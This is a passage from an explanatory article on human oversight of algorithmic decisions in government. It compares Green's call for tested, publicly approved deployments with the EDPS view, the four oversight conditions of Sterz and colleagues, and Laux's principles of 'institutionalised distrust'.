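If decisions required a lot of discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy, people would decide alone. If decisions required little discretion and the algorithm was trustworthy, it could make most or all of them. In other cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

Green's example of the last step is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

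In the benefits example, the third step would show that the officer improves on the tool's results when she reviews only flagged claims but worsens them when she reviews every claim. Under the AI Act, the agency could call either arrangement human oversight, but it would find the second hard to defend if it had to publish these results.

Green's proposal has drawbacks too. Laboratory tests can be a poor guide to everyday work. An agency would also have to justify introducing an algorithm but not its existing way of making decisions, which may be worse. In Colorado, researchers had to let social workers use the tool on real cases to learn that it reduced injuries. Green's rule, if strictly enforced, would have delayed that trial until laboratory studies had shown a benefit, and studies using written cases might not have shown one. Allowing small randomised trials before full approval would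 address much of this objection.

### Replies to Green

The EDPS accepts much of Green's argument. It agrees that human oversight cannot fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. But it still considers oversight one useful safeguard among several, provided organisations design it carefully and base the design on evidence.

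The EDPS builds on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who name four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to intervene, have the information needed to evaluate the output, be free to override it, and have intentions that suit the role. All four seem necessary, and the Polish advisers clearly lacked the third. But they may not be sufficient. The benefits officer could have every document, complete freedom and the best intentions, and still be unable to tell a seasonal worker from someone hiding wages. Only a test on cases with known answers would show whether the officer can tell them apart.

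Another reply comes from Laux, who proposed "institutionalised distrust" in 2023. The idea comes from theories of democracy, in which elections, courts and a free press make governments more trustworthy because they do not depend on officials being honest or competent. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI. As the EDPS summarises his proposal, it has six principles:

- Organisations justify in detailed reports why they use a system.
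- People in oversight roles serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people or bodies take part in decisions.
- Each body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- Organisations disclose how oversight works, including the results of tests of its performance.

These measures answer part of Green's first criticism, since they don't rely on any single reviewer being good at spotting errors. Rotation might also help with the blame problem, because an auditor who will soon leave has less reason to protect the managers who chose the tool. But several reviewers who share a false belief about claimants will not correct one another, and the EDPS cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Going to court helps only people who know a decision was wrong and can afford to fight it. Laux does not claim that his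 principles would remove all risk.

Laux and Green agree that organisations should justify their systems and publish evidence of how well people oversee them. The main difference is that Green would not let an agency use an algorithm until the agency had produced this evidence and won public approval.

In either case, someone has to decide what to measure, and the EDPS says standard measures of human oversight are urgently needed. Any such standard would have to count how many correct outputs reviewers rejected, as well as how many incorrect ones. Otherwise, an agency could get a perfect score by telling its officers to reject everything.
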